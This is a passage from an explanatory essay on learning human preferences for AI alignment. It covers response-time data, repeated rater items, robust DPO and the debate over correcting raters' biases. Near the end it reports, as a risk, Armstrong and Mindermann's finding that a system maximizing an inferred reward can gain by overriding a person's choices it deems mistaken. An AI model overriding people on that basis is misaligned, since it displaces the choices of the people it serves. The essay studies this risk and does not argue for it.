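Choices alone barely distinguish a reward gap of 3 from a gap of 4, but the average response time is a quarter shorter at the larger gap. Response times are most useful where raters nearly all agree. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, when rewards are weighted sums of known features, the variance of an estimate from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. The variance grows far more slowly when the estimate also uses response times. Their method outperformed choice-only learning in experiments on synthetic data and on preferences between images.

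Economists have found similar benefits with real decisions. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) applied such a method to an experiment on choices between earlier and later rewards, and using response times changed the estimates of economically important quantities. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites evidence that people also infer the strength of others' preferences from response times, including when they bargain.

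Text is harder to handle than images because the recorded time includes reading time, which Sawarni and colleagues note may depend on the text. Reading two 300-word answers takes a couple of minutes, while the decision may take only a few seconds. Sawarni and colleagues treat the reading time and the threshold as known in their main results, but they show that small errors in the reading time have little effect.

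They also assume that all raters share one reward. In the earlier example, 60% of raters preferred A by 1 and 40% preferred B by 5, so B was better by 1.4 on average. When a = 1, dividing the average choice (counting A as 1 and B as −1) by the average time gives the reward gap for a single rater. For this mixed group, the same calculation gives about 0.1 in favor of A. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) instead allows each rater a different reward gap and estimates the average. If this works on real raters, it would supply the information about strength of preference that anonymous choices lack.

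Response times can't show whether a strong preference is a mistake. A rater who instantly rejects an answer because it looks too long will appear to have a strong preference for the shorter one.

### Repeated items

Using raters' inconsistency on repeated pairs to set ε, the flip rate in robust DPO, would count the same errors twice. The self-agreement rate of 68% in the earlier test, for example, could mean that raters depart from their usual choice 20% of the time. If they pick A 80% of the time because they mildly prefer it, Bradley-Terry already accounts for the other 20%. Setting ε to 20% would correct for those choices again, raising A's share to 100% and turning a mild preference into an absolute one.

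Repeated items are more useful for finding labels that contain little information. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest excluding or giving less weight to answers from people who have no real preference, and redesigning the question when its wording or layout causes inconsistent answers. They also acknowledge that repetition can miss misunderstandings, because a rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative, when the developer meant emotionally supportive, can give the same answer every time.

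### Which departures are errors

Even a perfect description of a rater's habits would not determine which ones to correct. For example, a loss-averse rater puts extra weight on faults, which could be a bias or a real concern about harm.

Economists often ask what a person would choose with full information, unlimited ability to reason and complete self-control. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker proposed in 2001 that doctors and others who decide on a patient's behalf should correct the patient's stated preferences for loss aversion and probability weighting. They treat expected utility as the right standard and prospect theory as a description of how people's answers depart from it. For raters, this would mean estimating λ and dividing it out. The case for correction is strongest when the raters themselves would accept it. For example, few raters who missed a false claim would want a model to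 learn from that choice.

In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that this approach treats each person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts them. Psychology gives little reason to think such an inner agent exists. Suppose a cafeteria's layout affects whether a customer takes cake or fruit. Even with perfect information and reasoning, the customer might find cake more appealing when it is at the front. That feeling isn't a mistake in reasoning, so removing mistakes need not reveal one true preference between cake and fruit.

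The same problem can arise when a rater prefers whichever answer they read first. Removing loss aversion from the formula gives a definite winner but doesn't prove the rater preferred it all along. The criticism is much less damaging when the rater has misread a fact, because then they are wrong about something specific.

People also disagree about what rationality requires. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky that used problems like the stock-index bet offered to money managers. Participants disagreed about which pattern of choices was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Asking raters to identify their own errors would help, but their answers could depend on how the question was worded. Correcting for errors also carries a risk. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system that maximizes an inferred reward can gain by overriding an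 imperfectly rational person's choices, and that its potential gain grows with the number of errors it attributes to that person.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton question whether AI systems should aim to match people's preferences at all. They argue that preferences are a poor summary of human values, because a ranking leaves out the reasons behind it and some values have no common scale. They also deny that rationality requires people to maximize expected utility, the standard that purification relies on. They propose that an AI system should instead follow norms that suit its social role and that the people it affects agree on.

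On this view, the weight a medical assistant gives to faults depends on how cautious a medical assistant ought to be, not on whether a particular rater is loss averse. A brainstorming assistant could reasonably be much less cautious. Once people have agreed on a standard, departing from it is a well-defined error, and repeated items or questions with known answers can help measure how often raters make it. But raters would still misread answers and favor confident ones, so developers would still need a choice model. They would also need a fair way to set the standard when the people affected disagree about how much caution they want.
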